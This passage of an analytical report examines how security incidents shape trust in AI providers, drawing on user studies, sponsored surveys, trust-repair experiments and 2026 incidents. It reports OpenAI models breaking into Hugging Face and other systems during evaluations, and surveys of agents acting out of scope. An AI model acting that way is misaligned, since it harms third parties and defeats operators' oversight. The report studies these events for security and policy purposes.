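*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied whether people notice a wrong answer when an AI system explains it well. Its 205 participants each saw 40 questions from subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, along with an AI system's answer to each question and an explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

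People said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

The near-identical ratings may partly result from how Fan and colleagues divided the answers. A participant who spots a mistake will probably say that she relied on her own knowledge, so her low rating is not counted among those based on the explanation. Across all answers, participants trusted correct ones about 0.37 points more than incorrect ones, so they could tell the difference, but not very well.

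How well participants could tell wrong answers from correct ones depended on the question. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. In biology, medicine and health, wrong answers scored 5.10 and correct ones 4.76. In mathematics and logic, where participants could follow the reasoning, wrong answers scored a full point lower. Patients would therefore be likely to miss an attack on medical advice, where it could do the most harm.

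Fan and colleagues also examined whether a bad answer makes people more careful with the next one. They found almost no effect. The next rating differed by about 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was correct. Average trust gradually fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

In the study, trust averaged 4.1 after one detected attack and about 2 after ten in a row. However, an attack counted as detected whenever a participant gave a rating of 3 or less, so someone who distrusted everything the system said would produce a long run of detections followed by another low rating. The pattern could come from differences between people as well as from experience, so it is weak evidence that repeated attacks reduce trust.

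### Developers and generated code

Software developers should be better able to judge an AI system's security, at least when they can read the code it writes. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to complete a small web application and to pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version.

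Jost and colleagues checked each working program for five common weaknesses and gave a point for each one that the developer had avoided:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured security, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of their security | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Trust in Gemini to write secure code, out of 7 | not asked | 4.20 | 4.06 |

The differences in measured security between the groups were not statistically significant. Trust in the free and paid versions was also about the same.

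The developers' own ratings seem too high, although Jost and colleagues do not report whether the more confident individuals wrote safer code. Over 90% of the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends commands in a logged-in user's name, and only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent it. Developers who do not think of a weakness will not look for it in generated code either.

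When developers explained why they trusted Gemini, 41 said they could check its suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources, 17 said the suggestions mostly worked, and six mentioned Google's reputation. The most common reason for mistrust was code that did not work (26 people). Twenty-two distrusted its security suggestions in particular, citing problems such as outdated advice or hallucinations. The reasons Jost and colleagues describe concern the output and how it was made, and none involves a past breach of Gemini or Google.

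That is understandable, since a developer can run a suggestion in seconds and see whether it works. But working code may be insecure, and one participant admitted not knowing enough about security to tell. Usefulness is easy to observe, as the accurate directions were in the chatbot experiment, and people can mistake it for evidence of security.

### Whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

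These experiments offer only indirect evidence for Trent's claim that people blame "AI" as a whole when one company fails, though the claim is plausible. Fan and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI in general before and after the 40 questions. Most people's opinion stayed the same, although three-quarters of the answers they had seen were wrong. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved in the opposite direction.

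This is a weak test of whether one system's failure damages the reputation of others, because participants often did not realise that an answer was wrong. A well-publicised breach might have that effect.

People apply their general opinions about AI to particular systems. In the chatbot experiment, one participant rated even the sound chatbot low because they thought AI was so easy to manipulate, and another simply disliked AI. Trust in a company can also extend to its products, as with the developers who trusted Gemini because Google had made it. Neither observation shows how a competitor's breach affects trust in a careful provider.

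Spillover would also make the effects of incidents harder to measure. Suppose a breach at one provider lowers its users' trust by 0.5 points and lowers trust in a rival by 0.3. A comparison of the two providers would show an effect of only 0.2 points.

### Opinion polls and usage

The public was already wary of AI before one of OpenAI's models took part in an autonomous attack in July 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults that June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*).

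Pew published the results in mid-August, so a reader could easily take them for a reaction to the attack. They also measure something broader than trust in a provider's security. Some people may worry about AI because they think it works well, and in the same poll, 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next two decades.

Australian polls from before July show that distrust can have little effect on use. According to the Australian Computer Society, only 4% of people in a government privacy survey thought AI companies deserved their trust. OpenAI had also entered the 20 least trusted companies, at number 19, in a survey of 17,310 Australians by the polling firm Roy Morgan. Yet 10.5 million Australians used ChatGPT, about 77% of the country's AI users. Google was more distrusted, at number 15, and about 5 million people used Gemini.

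Distrust may still have effects that these figures don't measure. Some people may have given up AI or used it less, and the number of users doesn't show how much each one tells it. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, said of Google that distrust does not make everyone stop using it tomorrow, but makes people less forgiving and leaves the company more exposed when alternatives appear. On that view, a bad record might do little harm for years and then make customers leave faster once a good competitor arrives.

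Rankings are also a poor way to detect the effect of an incident, because a company can move up the list of distrusted companies when others improve. The ranking of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, worsened by 11 places in the same survey. Levine attributed this to concerns about ethics and anti-competitive behaviour.

Even a sharp fall in trust in the months after July would not show that the attack caused it, because new products, job losses and other news could also have affected trust. The Facebook study could separate the effect of being a victim from the general mood because it surveyed the same people before and after, and some of them turned out not to be victims. A poll about AI would also need to follow the same people, and to include some who had not heard about the incident or did not use the provider. If trust fell equally among people who knew about the attack and people who did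 not, something else was probably responsible.

### Varying the record itself

The breach studies measure reactions to one disclosed incident, mostly at companies that did not sell AI. The AI experiments measure whether people notice bad output as they receive it. None of these studies gave people systems with different security histories and measured how much they relied on each, so they leave open whether people would give an assistant access to their email if they knew it had had three breaches in two years.

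In an experiment by Yin and others, which Lit and colleagues summarise, participants saw a stated accuracy for a machine learning model that predicted the results of speed dating. The stated accuracy affected their trust, but much less once they had seen how accurate the model was in practice. Months of good performance would not show users that a security record was misleading in the same way, though they might still make users forget an accurate one.

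Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same assistant and randomly varying what they read about its history. Some would read that it had no known incidents, and others that it had several. Researchers could then record which files people upload, which permissions they grant and whether they check its work. These choices would show the kind of partial withdrawal seen among customers of Zomato and Ashley Madison, which a question about trust could miss.

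Such a test would need many participants if the effect is small. For a comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each is

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The effect of the Facebook notice on trust was *d* = 0.17, so an experiment looking for an effect of that size would need about 550 people in each group. Surveying everyone both before and after would reduce the number, but following them for six months would raise it again, since about half of the Facebook participants had dropped out by then.

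Researchers would also need to vary how secure the assistant is, or at least how strong the evidence in its history is. If people upload fewer files after reading about any incident at all, the record has changed their behaviour without helping them tell a safe assistant from a dangerous one. Their trust would be better calibrated only if they shared less with an assistant that had a serious unrepaired weakness than with one whose provider had found and fixed a minor fault.

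## Whether organisations act on a supplier's record

A company that buys an AI service should be better able than a private user to act on a security record. It has staff who can read the record, contracts that can require the supplier to explain itself, and more to lose. The staff may also have a personal stake. In a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, 69% worried about their own liability, and most counted AI agents as a possible insider threat, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

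Some organisations have reacted strongly to incidents at AI companies, mostly by limiting what an AI system can access. There is little evidence that they leave a supplier because of its record.

### The choices open to an operator

An operator that learns of an incident at its supplier can:

- refuse or suspend the service
- restrict data, for instance by keeping client files out of it
- restrict permissions, so that an agent can read a calendar but not send email
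- require a person to approve certain actions
- change supplier
- carry on as before.

The right safeguard depends on the incident. If the supplier leaked stored conversations, sending it less data limits the harm from another leak, but having a manager approve the agent's emails does not. If the supplier's agent broke into another company's systems, tighter permissions and human approval are more useful.

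Changing supplier helps only if the new one is safer, which was hard to establish in 2026. After OpenAI's models compromised the AI company Hugging Face in July, further disclosures described similar incidents with models from Anthropic, Meta and Google (Alspach, 2026, *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*).

Operators can also stay with a supplier but use a weaker model. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), the chief executive of QBurst, an engineering company, recommended less capable and cheaper models for most businesses, partly for security reasons.

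### Bans and restrictions

The best-known bans date from 2023, when Apple, Samsung, Verizon and several large banks, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, according to The Verge's *Big Tech is already warning us about AI privacy problems*. They feared that confidential data would leak, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed unless they opted out. In March a bug had also shown some users other people's data. But ChatGPT was only about six months old and had little track record, so these bans were mostly precautions.

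At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the leak caused by the bug along with concerns about training data and children's access. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The authority had set conditions for lifting the order, so OpenAI had a direct reason to make the changes.

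Bans often have exceptions. The US Department of Homeland Security blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees, but the acting head of its cyber defence agency got special permission to use it. He then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version, and the agency's monitoring flagged the uploads, according to TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT*. This was a failure by the customer, so it belongs in the agency's record and is weak evidence about OpenAI's security.

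The clearest reaction to a supplier's public record came from American banks in late 2026. Several large and mid-sized banks, none of them victims of the incidents at AI companies, set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* said that, as a result, banks were separating their agents from critical systems, limiting how long agents could keep working, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. One source said the Hugging Face attack had also discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

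Under these restrictions, a bank that shuts down an agent may interrupt its own work, so banks were testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*. This evidence is limited because nobody named the banks and some of the controls existed before the attack.

The banks treated the attack as evidence about AI agents in general. Limits on an agent's access apply whichever company's model it runs on, so OpenAI may lose no more business from them than its competitors do. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv similarly told clients that the incidents were a "repeatable risk pattern" and not a one-off flaw, as Alspach reported. Her firm sells help with such risks, and some of the incidents happened in tests with deliberately reduced safeguards, which most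 businesses would never run. Still, a bank can reasonably learn from another company's accident without deciding which supplier is worst. But a careful supplier gains little if customers restrict every supplier's agents equally, which is the same drawback Trent described for public opinion.

Public agencies reacted less visibly. After OpenAI's agents were active on American government websites, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Education Department said its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases, according to Hindustan Times. Both agencies were responding as website owners, and their statements did not address whether they would use OpenAI's products. The government's cloud programme had cleared OpenAI's models for official use weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

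The US government temporarily suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in 2026. When The Harris Poll asked chief information officers about the suspension, 75% said they planned to use more models to keep their businesses running, and 74% were turning to open-source models as a safeguard, according to Decideo's *Etude Dataiku*. These are plans rather than completed moves, and they concern the risk of losing access to a model.

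Adding suppliers protects against that risk but can make a leak more likely. If two suppliers hold the same data and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

A company that wants a spare supplier could avoid most of this extra exposure by sending the spare no sensitive data until the main supplier fails.

### Incidents with an organisation's own agents

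Most surveys ask organisations about their own agents. An organisation that sees its assistant delete a file might tighten the assistant's permissions without knowing anything about the supplier's history. The organisation might also have caused the deletion itself, for example by giving the assistant access to the wrong folder.

Companies that sell security or AI software sponsored many of the surveys published in 2026. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* reports a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports Illumio's survey, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports one from Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey that the research firm EMA conducted for Cequence Security. Rubrik, which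 sells data recovery, supported the survey in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

Their results, with the one from Trellix, range from 31% to 98%, partly because they counted different things:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise, supported by Rubrik | More than 800 business decision-makers | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |
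| Trellix | 600 chief information security officers | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Salt Labs | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected action that was not intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |
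| Harris Poll for Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent that violated policy, intent or expectations, with an actual impact | 31% |

EMA also asked about harm, and 29% of its respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation. That is close to the Harris Poll's 31%, so about three in ten is a more informative figure than the headlines about nearly every company. In the Harris Poll, 48% also said they had caught the problem before it affected customers, finances, compliance or operations.

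Even the 31% figure covers more than security incidents. The Harris Poll asked about agents that had violated the business's intentions while staying within their technical limits. An agent that offered customers too large a discount could qualify even if it used only systems it was permitted to use.

National differences are also hard to interpret. In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, Cawley (2026) puts the share reporting an impact at 53% in Britain but 18% in the United Arab Emirates, where companies ran the most agents. The Emirati companies may control their agents better, notice fewer problems, or be less willing to admit them.

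The survey cannot show how the Hugging Face attack changed behaviour either. The Harris Poll collected its answers between 9 and 29 July, according to Báo Mới's *81% doanh nghiệp mất kiểm soát các Agent AI*, so some CIOs answered before they could have heard of the attack and others answered afterwards.

### How sponsors may colour the results

A company that sells controls for AI agents benefits if buyers think incidents are common and controls are weak. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* makes this point about Dataiku, which sells tools for managing AI. A company can make a survey it sponsors support that view without falsifying anything, by defining incidents broadly, asking about the controls it sells, and putting the most alarming answer in the headline.

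The wording of survey findings can matter a lot. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 decision-makers at large companies for *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a report that HFS Research produced with Infosys, an IT services company. They write that more than half acknowledged the need for a major redesign of their cybersecurity, but in their figures 23% said they needed significant upgrades. The "more than half" seems to include another 29% who said they already had measures they could adapt.

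The same survey asked how comfortable organisations were with letting agents access and act on sensitive data:

- 12% were comfortable and trusted agents to use it responsibly.
- 53% were selective and gave access under clear rules for particular uses.
- 26% were cautious and allowed only limited access with strict oversight.
- 8% were very uncomfortable and actively restricted access.

Daher and colleagues summarise the first answer as comfort with "broad access", a phrase the option did not contain. A hospital that lets an agent read test results but not psychiatric notes would probably have chosen the second answer, although it trusts the agent with very sensitive data. The low figure of 12% for the first answer is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, and only 8% chose the most restrictive option.

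Among the companies that Daher and colleagues call pioneers, 59% were comfortable. This is weak evidence that experience with agents builds trust, because there were only about 30 pioneers, and their typical characteristics already include high comfort with autonomous decisions. Survey respondents were also not asked whether a supplier's past incidents had influenced their answers.

A statistical agency or a regulator with nothing to sell would produce a more neutral survey. It could ask the same organisations the same questions every year, count only incidents they had evidence of, and ask separately whether news about a supplier had led them to change anything.

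### Whether organisations can trace what happened

An organisation can hold a supplier responsible for an incident only if it can work out what its agent did. Many cannot, although the proportion again depends on what respondents are asked. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems accessed data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

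Similar proportions had trouble producing records in other surveys. In EMA's, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of an agent's activity over the previous 30 days. Cawley reported that 49% of British CIOs in the Harris Poll survey could produce an audit trail. A French regulator would probably get fewer full explanations, since only 27% of CIOs there were absolutely certain they could completely reconstruct an agent's decision on request, according to Alliancy's *Les DSI dépassés par les déploiements d'agents IA qu'ils ne maîtrisent plus*.

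In a stricter test by Salt Labs, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently follow the complete path of every agent, from the first instruction through the tools it used to the outcome. Following this path is much harder than listing the files one agent opened, because an agent may pass work to other agents and outside services. More than 60% thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before.

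Suppose an agent sends a client list to a stranger. The supplier's model may have followed a hidden instruction, an employee may have given the agent too much access, or someone may have stolen the agent's password. Without a record of the agent's actions, the operator cannot tell which happened. It may blame the supplier for its own mistake, or keep a dangerous product because it assumes the mistake was its own.

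Some organisations do not know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 68% of organisations were highly confident in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. At least half of the organisations were therefore in both groups. The two results can both be accurate if these organisations became confident after finding the unknown agents.

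### Wider permissions despite incidents

In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About 75% had seen a security issue or warning sign, so at least about 45% must have reported both. The survey also found that 56% of organisations were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before, according to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*.

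This looks like miscalibrated trust, but an organisation can know that an agent is risky and still benefit from using it. It gains by widening an agent's permissions if

extra benefit > extra probability of harm × average loss

Suppose wider permissions save a company $400,000 a year but create a 30% annual chance of a small incident that costs $100,000 and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $30 million. The expected loss is $330,000 a year, which is less than the savings. If the chance of a disaster is 2%, the expected loss rises to $630,000 and the company should keep the old limits.

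The company can infer little about its risk of disaster from a clean record, since even a 2% annual risk leaves an 82% chance of ten years without one. The small incidents it sees every few years may have quite different causes from a disaster. It would learn more by checking exactly what the agent can access and how quickly someone could stop it.

Many organisations lack that information. Only 17.5% of respondents in the Salt Labs survey could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly, and 10% of CIOs in the Harris Poll survey could reliably find and contain one across their systems within one to two hours. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for the task, so some of that confidence is probably misplaced.

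Other organisations match permissions to risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, while only 13% ran fully autonomous agents. This resembles the specific trust that Lee and See describe. But when an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically. Another 38% required a person's approval, which works only if that person has time to check.

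Organisations may also be relying on agents more than they trust them. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 90% said pressure from competitors was leading them to deploy agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. In the Harris Poll survey, reported by Alliancy, 87% of CIOs said their chief executive had made their job depend on results from AI. A CIO in that position might extend an agent's access despite doubts about its security, even if the supplier's record got worse.

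The benefits are uncertain too. ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* reports that more than 80% of over 1,600 IT and security leaders told Rubrik that overseeing agents manually took more effort than the agents saved. If that were generally true, agents would currently offer no benefit to weigh against the risk. Companies might still expand their use of agents because they hope the technology will improve or fear falling behind. Rubrik sells recovery tools, so its figure deserves the same caution as the rest.

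In EMA's survey, 30% of pilot projects with agents had been paused indefinitely or discontinued. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of these stalled projects, which suggests that they contributed to stopping about 15% of all pilots. The concerns did not necessarily follow an incident. Many organisations also left the agents' passwords and access in place after the pilot stopped, so stopping did not always remove the risk.

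Another common mistake is to deploy AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which 62% of respondents to Illumio's survey agreed they had done. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Help Net Security that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work. He said they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. His company sells software for restricting access, but his advice is simple to follow. He advises organisations to start with the agent that can reach the most valuable data, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and block everything else.

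A trade that makes sense for the company can be bad for its customers. In the earlier example with a 2% risk, suppose customers bear $20 million of the $30 million loss and cannot recover it. The company then expects to lose only $230,000 a year and gains by widening the agent's permissions, although the total expected loss exceeds the benefit. The company could make this choice even if its trust in the agent were perfectly calibrated, and better information about the supplier would not change the choice unless the company also had to pay for its customers' losses.

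## Whether the handling of an incident restores trust

After identical breaches, one provider might telephone its customers the next morning while another keeps quiet until a newspaper calls. The breaches reflect on the ability of both providers, but their responses may lead customers to different conclusions about their integrity.

Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as efforts to restore trust after an actual or perceived violation. It usually takes the form of an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, and companies can also offer compensation. To measure the effect of a response, researchers have to keep the incident the same and change only the response, which they can do in an experiment but not with real incidents. For example, share prices fell more after breaches when companies disclosed fewer details, but this may partly be because companies say less about worse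 breaches.

### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her references had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In some versions the references blamed her poor knowledge of the tax rules, and in others they claimed she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

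Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which other students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. These are the average ratings of how likely participants were to hire her, on a seven-point scale:

| Accusation | Before it | Just after it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Lack of integrity | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

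An apology restored more trust than a denial after a failure of competence, but less after a failure of integrity. Neither restored trust fully. The difference was larger when participants rated the applicant's integrity. When her references had accused her of acting on purpose, participants rated her integrity 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial.

Kim and colleagues explain this by how people weigh good and bad evidence. A skilled person can have a bad day, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and later success can outweigh it. But people expect an honest person never to cheat, so one admission of cheating counts heavily. Later honesty helps little, because dishonest people also behave honestly when somebody is watching. An apology both admits guilt and signals an intention to do better. The signal matters more than the admission after a mistake, but the admission matters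 more after a deception.

In this first experiment the accusation was only hearsay. In a second one, 444 students also read that the state accountancy board had investigated and found the applicant either guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty, her ratings were:

| Accusation | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Hiring, after apology | Hiring, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
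| Lack of competence | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Lack of integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

Participants were much less willing to hire an applicant who had lied about her guilt. But if she had acted on purpose, they rated her integrity about the same whether she had confessed or lied. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

These numbers give a guilty party a reason to lie. Suppose somebody who has deceived a client cares only about being hired, and *g* is the probability that an investigation will prove her guilt. Without proof, denial gains her 0.88 points over an apology (4.45 − 3.57). With proof, it costs her 1.25 points (4.07 − 2.82). Denial therefore pays if

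0.88(1 − *g*) > 1.25*g*

which is true when *g* is below about 41%. The threshold is rough because it combines two experiments with different participants. It suggests one way a good security record could help: reliable logs and outside investigations raise *g*, so that lying about an incident is less likely to pay. After a failure of competence, the applicant did better to apologise whether or not anyone later proved her guilt.

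A company's lawyers may advise it to neither confirm nor deny an incident. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested this kind of response in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. The response was a poor choice for failures of both competence and integrity. It does not dispute guilt, as a denial would, or signal that anything will improve, as an apology would.

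Students judging a job applicant may respond differently from customers judging a company. Fuoli et al. point out that researchers who study corporate crises have generally recommended apology, although the experiments on individuals favour denial in some cases. The experiments do resemble many AI incidents in that the participants were judging someone who had wronged a third party. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, most of the provider's customers are also judging a wrong done to someone else.

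A security incident can also look like either kind of failure. A provider that sets up a test environment badly seems careless, but one that knew the environment was unsafe and ran the test anyway seems to have put its own interests first. The experiments always used the same tax return and changed only the supposed reason for the error, so a provider's explanation of an incident may affect trust as much as its apology does.

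### Robots that keep failing

Some AI companies have disclosed repeated incidents, and research on robots offers some evidence about how repeated failures affect trust. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

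The evidence is mixed even for single failures. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. It also describes an experiment with 100 participants, in which people's attitudes towards robots made a difference, according to the abstract on the research archive CPS-VO. If the same is true of AI services, the same apology could reassure enthusiasts but do little for sceptics.

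*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that in experiments where a robot fails repeatedly, trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes. Customers of a provider that has a breach every two years have much longer to regain confidence than people who watch a robot drop three boxes in one session.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that a robot that promises to improve but keeps failing loses more trust than one that gave a simpler response. The paper also cites evidence that a robot's denial can do worse than no response. This seems to conflict with the results for the job applicant, who gained from denying that she had cheated. One likely reason for the difference is that people in robot experiments usually see the failure themselves, so they know the denial is false.

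Responses to an incident also differ in how easily anyone can check them. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot takes a parcel to the wrong room. In one version, the robot explains that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens. In another, it apologizes and promises to make sure the mistake does not happen again. Someone could check the explanation by inspecting the lens, but the robot could make the promise even if the lens were still dirty.

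### Chatbots that correct themselves

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) ran a small test of whether it helps to reveal a failure before somebody else does, using a chatbot called Drew. They recruited 120 people, though their statistics imply they analysed only about 102. Drew chatted with each participant about everyday things and then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the participant learned that the claim was wrong from Drew, from a second chatbot introduced as an expert, or from a web page.

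All three corrections worked equally well at changing what people believed. They had different effects on how people saw Drew, again on seven-point scales:

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| The expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| The web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Several participants said that the correction made Drew seem honest, or that the original claim must have been a mistake made in good faith.

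Sen and Lee's experiment shows that self-correction was better for a chatbot's credibility than correction by others. They conclude that only self-correction repaired the error without damaging credibility, but participants rated the chatbot, Drew, only at the end, and every version of Drew made an error. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Drew kept all the trust he had before. The error was also a harmless one about spinach, and people might not be as forgiving of a company that leaks their medical records, even if the company is the first to tell them.

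Other recent experiments with AI systems cover only part of the earlier findings. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, sympathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they disagreed about which apology was suitable when the chatbot had made something up. The experiment measured preferences and did not include a group without an apology, so it cannot show that any apology restored trust.

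There is therefore some evidence that the advice to apologise for failures of competence also applies to machines. None of these chatbot experiments tested whether denial works better than an apology after an apparent failure of integrity, or how people respond to a breach of their data.

An AI system's own apology may also be weak evidence of how it will behave in future. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied AI agents playing a game in which each could cooperate or exploit the other, then apologise and pay compensation. In two of the trials, agents running on a Mistral model gave identical apologies, but one paid three units in compensation and the other paid nothing. Across the models, neither apologetic language nor compensation was consistently associated with later cooperation. No humans took part, so the study does not show how people react to such apologies.

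### Compensation after the Sony breach

In 2011, intruders compromised more than 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network. Sony apologised, repaired the network and offered customers compensation that included a free month of membership and free game content. In *User Compensation as a Data Breach Recovery Action*, Goode, Hoehle and colleagues (2017) surveyed 144 customers in May, soon after the breach, about the compensation they expected, and again in July about what they had received.

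On average, customers expected more than they felt they got (4.99 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale). The effect of such gaps varied between the outcomes Goode and colleagues measured. Small gaps hardly affected people's opinion of the service or their intention to keep using it. When gaps were large, falling short of expectations did more harm than exceeding them did good.

People's intention to buy from Sony again was highest when the compensation matched what they expected, and both too little and too much lowered it. Goode and colleagues fitted this equation:

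intention = constant + 0.69*E* + 0.73*X* − 0.80*E*² + 1.05*EX* − 0.73*X*²

Here *E* is the compensation a customer experienced and *X* is what she expected, both measured from the middle of the scale. For a customer who expected a 5, *X* = 1. Leaving aside age and the other factors in the analysis, her intention equals the constant if she received a 4, is 0.94 above it if she received a 5, and is only 0.28 above it if she received a 6. The average customer was very close to expecting a 5 and receiving a 4, so by this equation Sony would have gained by offering more, but offering too much would have reduced the gain.

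Hoehle suggested in the University of Arkansas' *Meeting Customer Expectations Critical in Response to Data Breach, Study Finds* that an overly generous response can backfire because customers can take it as a sign that the breach was worse than the company has admitted.

The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments. Nobody assigned customers to packages at random, and happier customers may have remembered the same package as more generous. The first survey also took place after Sony apologised, so it cannot separate the effects of the compensation and the apology. *User compensation as a data breach recovery action* (2021), a later study with almost the same title, repeated the analysis for a breach at the retailer Home Depot, because it was unclear whether results from a gaming network would apply to other businesses.

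Compensating users fits some AI incidents better than others. A provider that leaks its users' conversations could offer them a free month of service. If its agent breaks into someone else's server, the server's owner is the one harmed, so a free month for the provider's users would make little sense.

### How AI companies handled the incidents of 2026

Nobody has measured how providers' handling of the following incidents affected users' trust, and the cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the response. The cases show what providers did, and the experiments suggest which parts of their responses might matter.

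#### Who disclosed first

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). In its technical account, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also identified two flaws in its own software and specified that the customer content involved was five datasets.

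OpenAI found the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in its own review. Anthropic disclosed incidents with its models on 30 July, while Google confirmed one only after a press report.

Voluntarily disclosing an incident is better evidence of honesty than confirming it once a journalist has the story. Suppose that half of all providers are open and half are secretive, and that open providers voluntarily disclose 90% of incidents and secretive ones 30%. A customer who sees a voluntary disclosure can then be 75% confident that the provider is open. If a journalist already has the story, an open provider will confirm it, but a secretive one will too, perhaps 95% of the time, because denial has become risky. A confirmation therefore raises the customer's confidence only from 50% to 51%.

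Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's confirmation, when journalists and customers had begun to ask about AI agents. An outsider can't tell from the date alone whether the disclosure was less voluntary than it looked or whether the attack prompted an honest company to check its own tests.

#### How long it took

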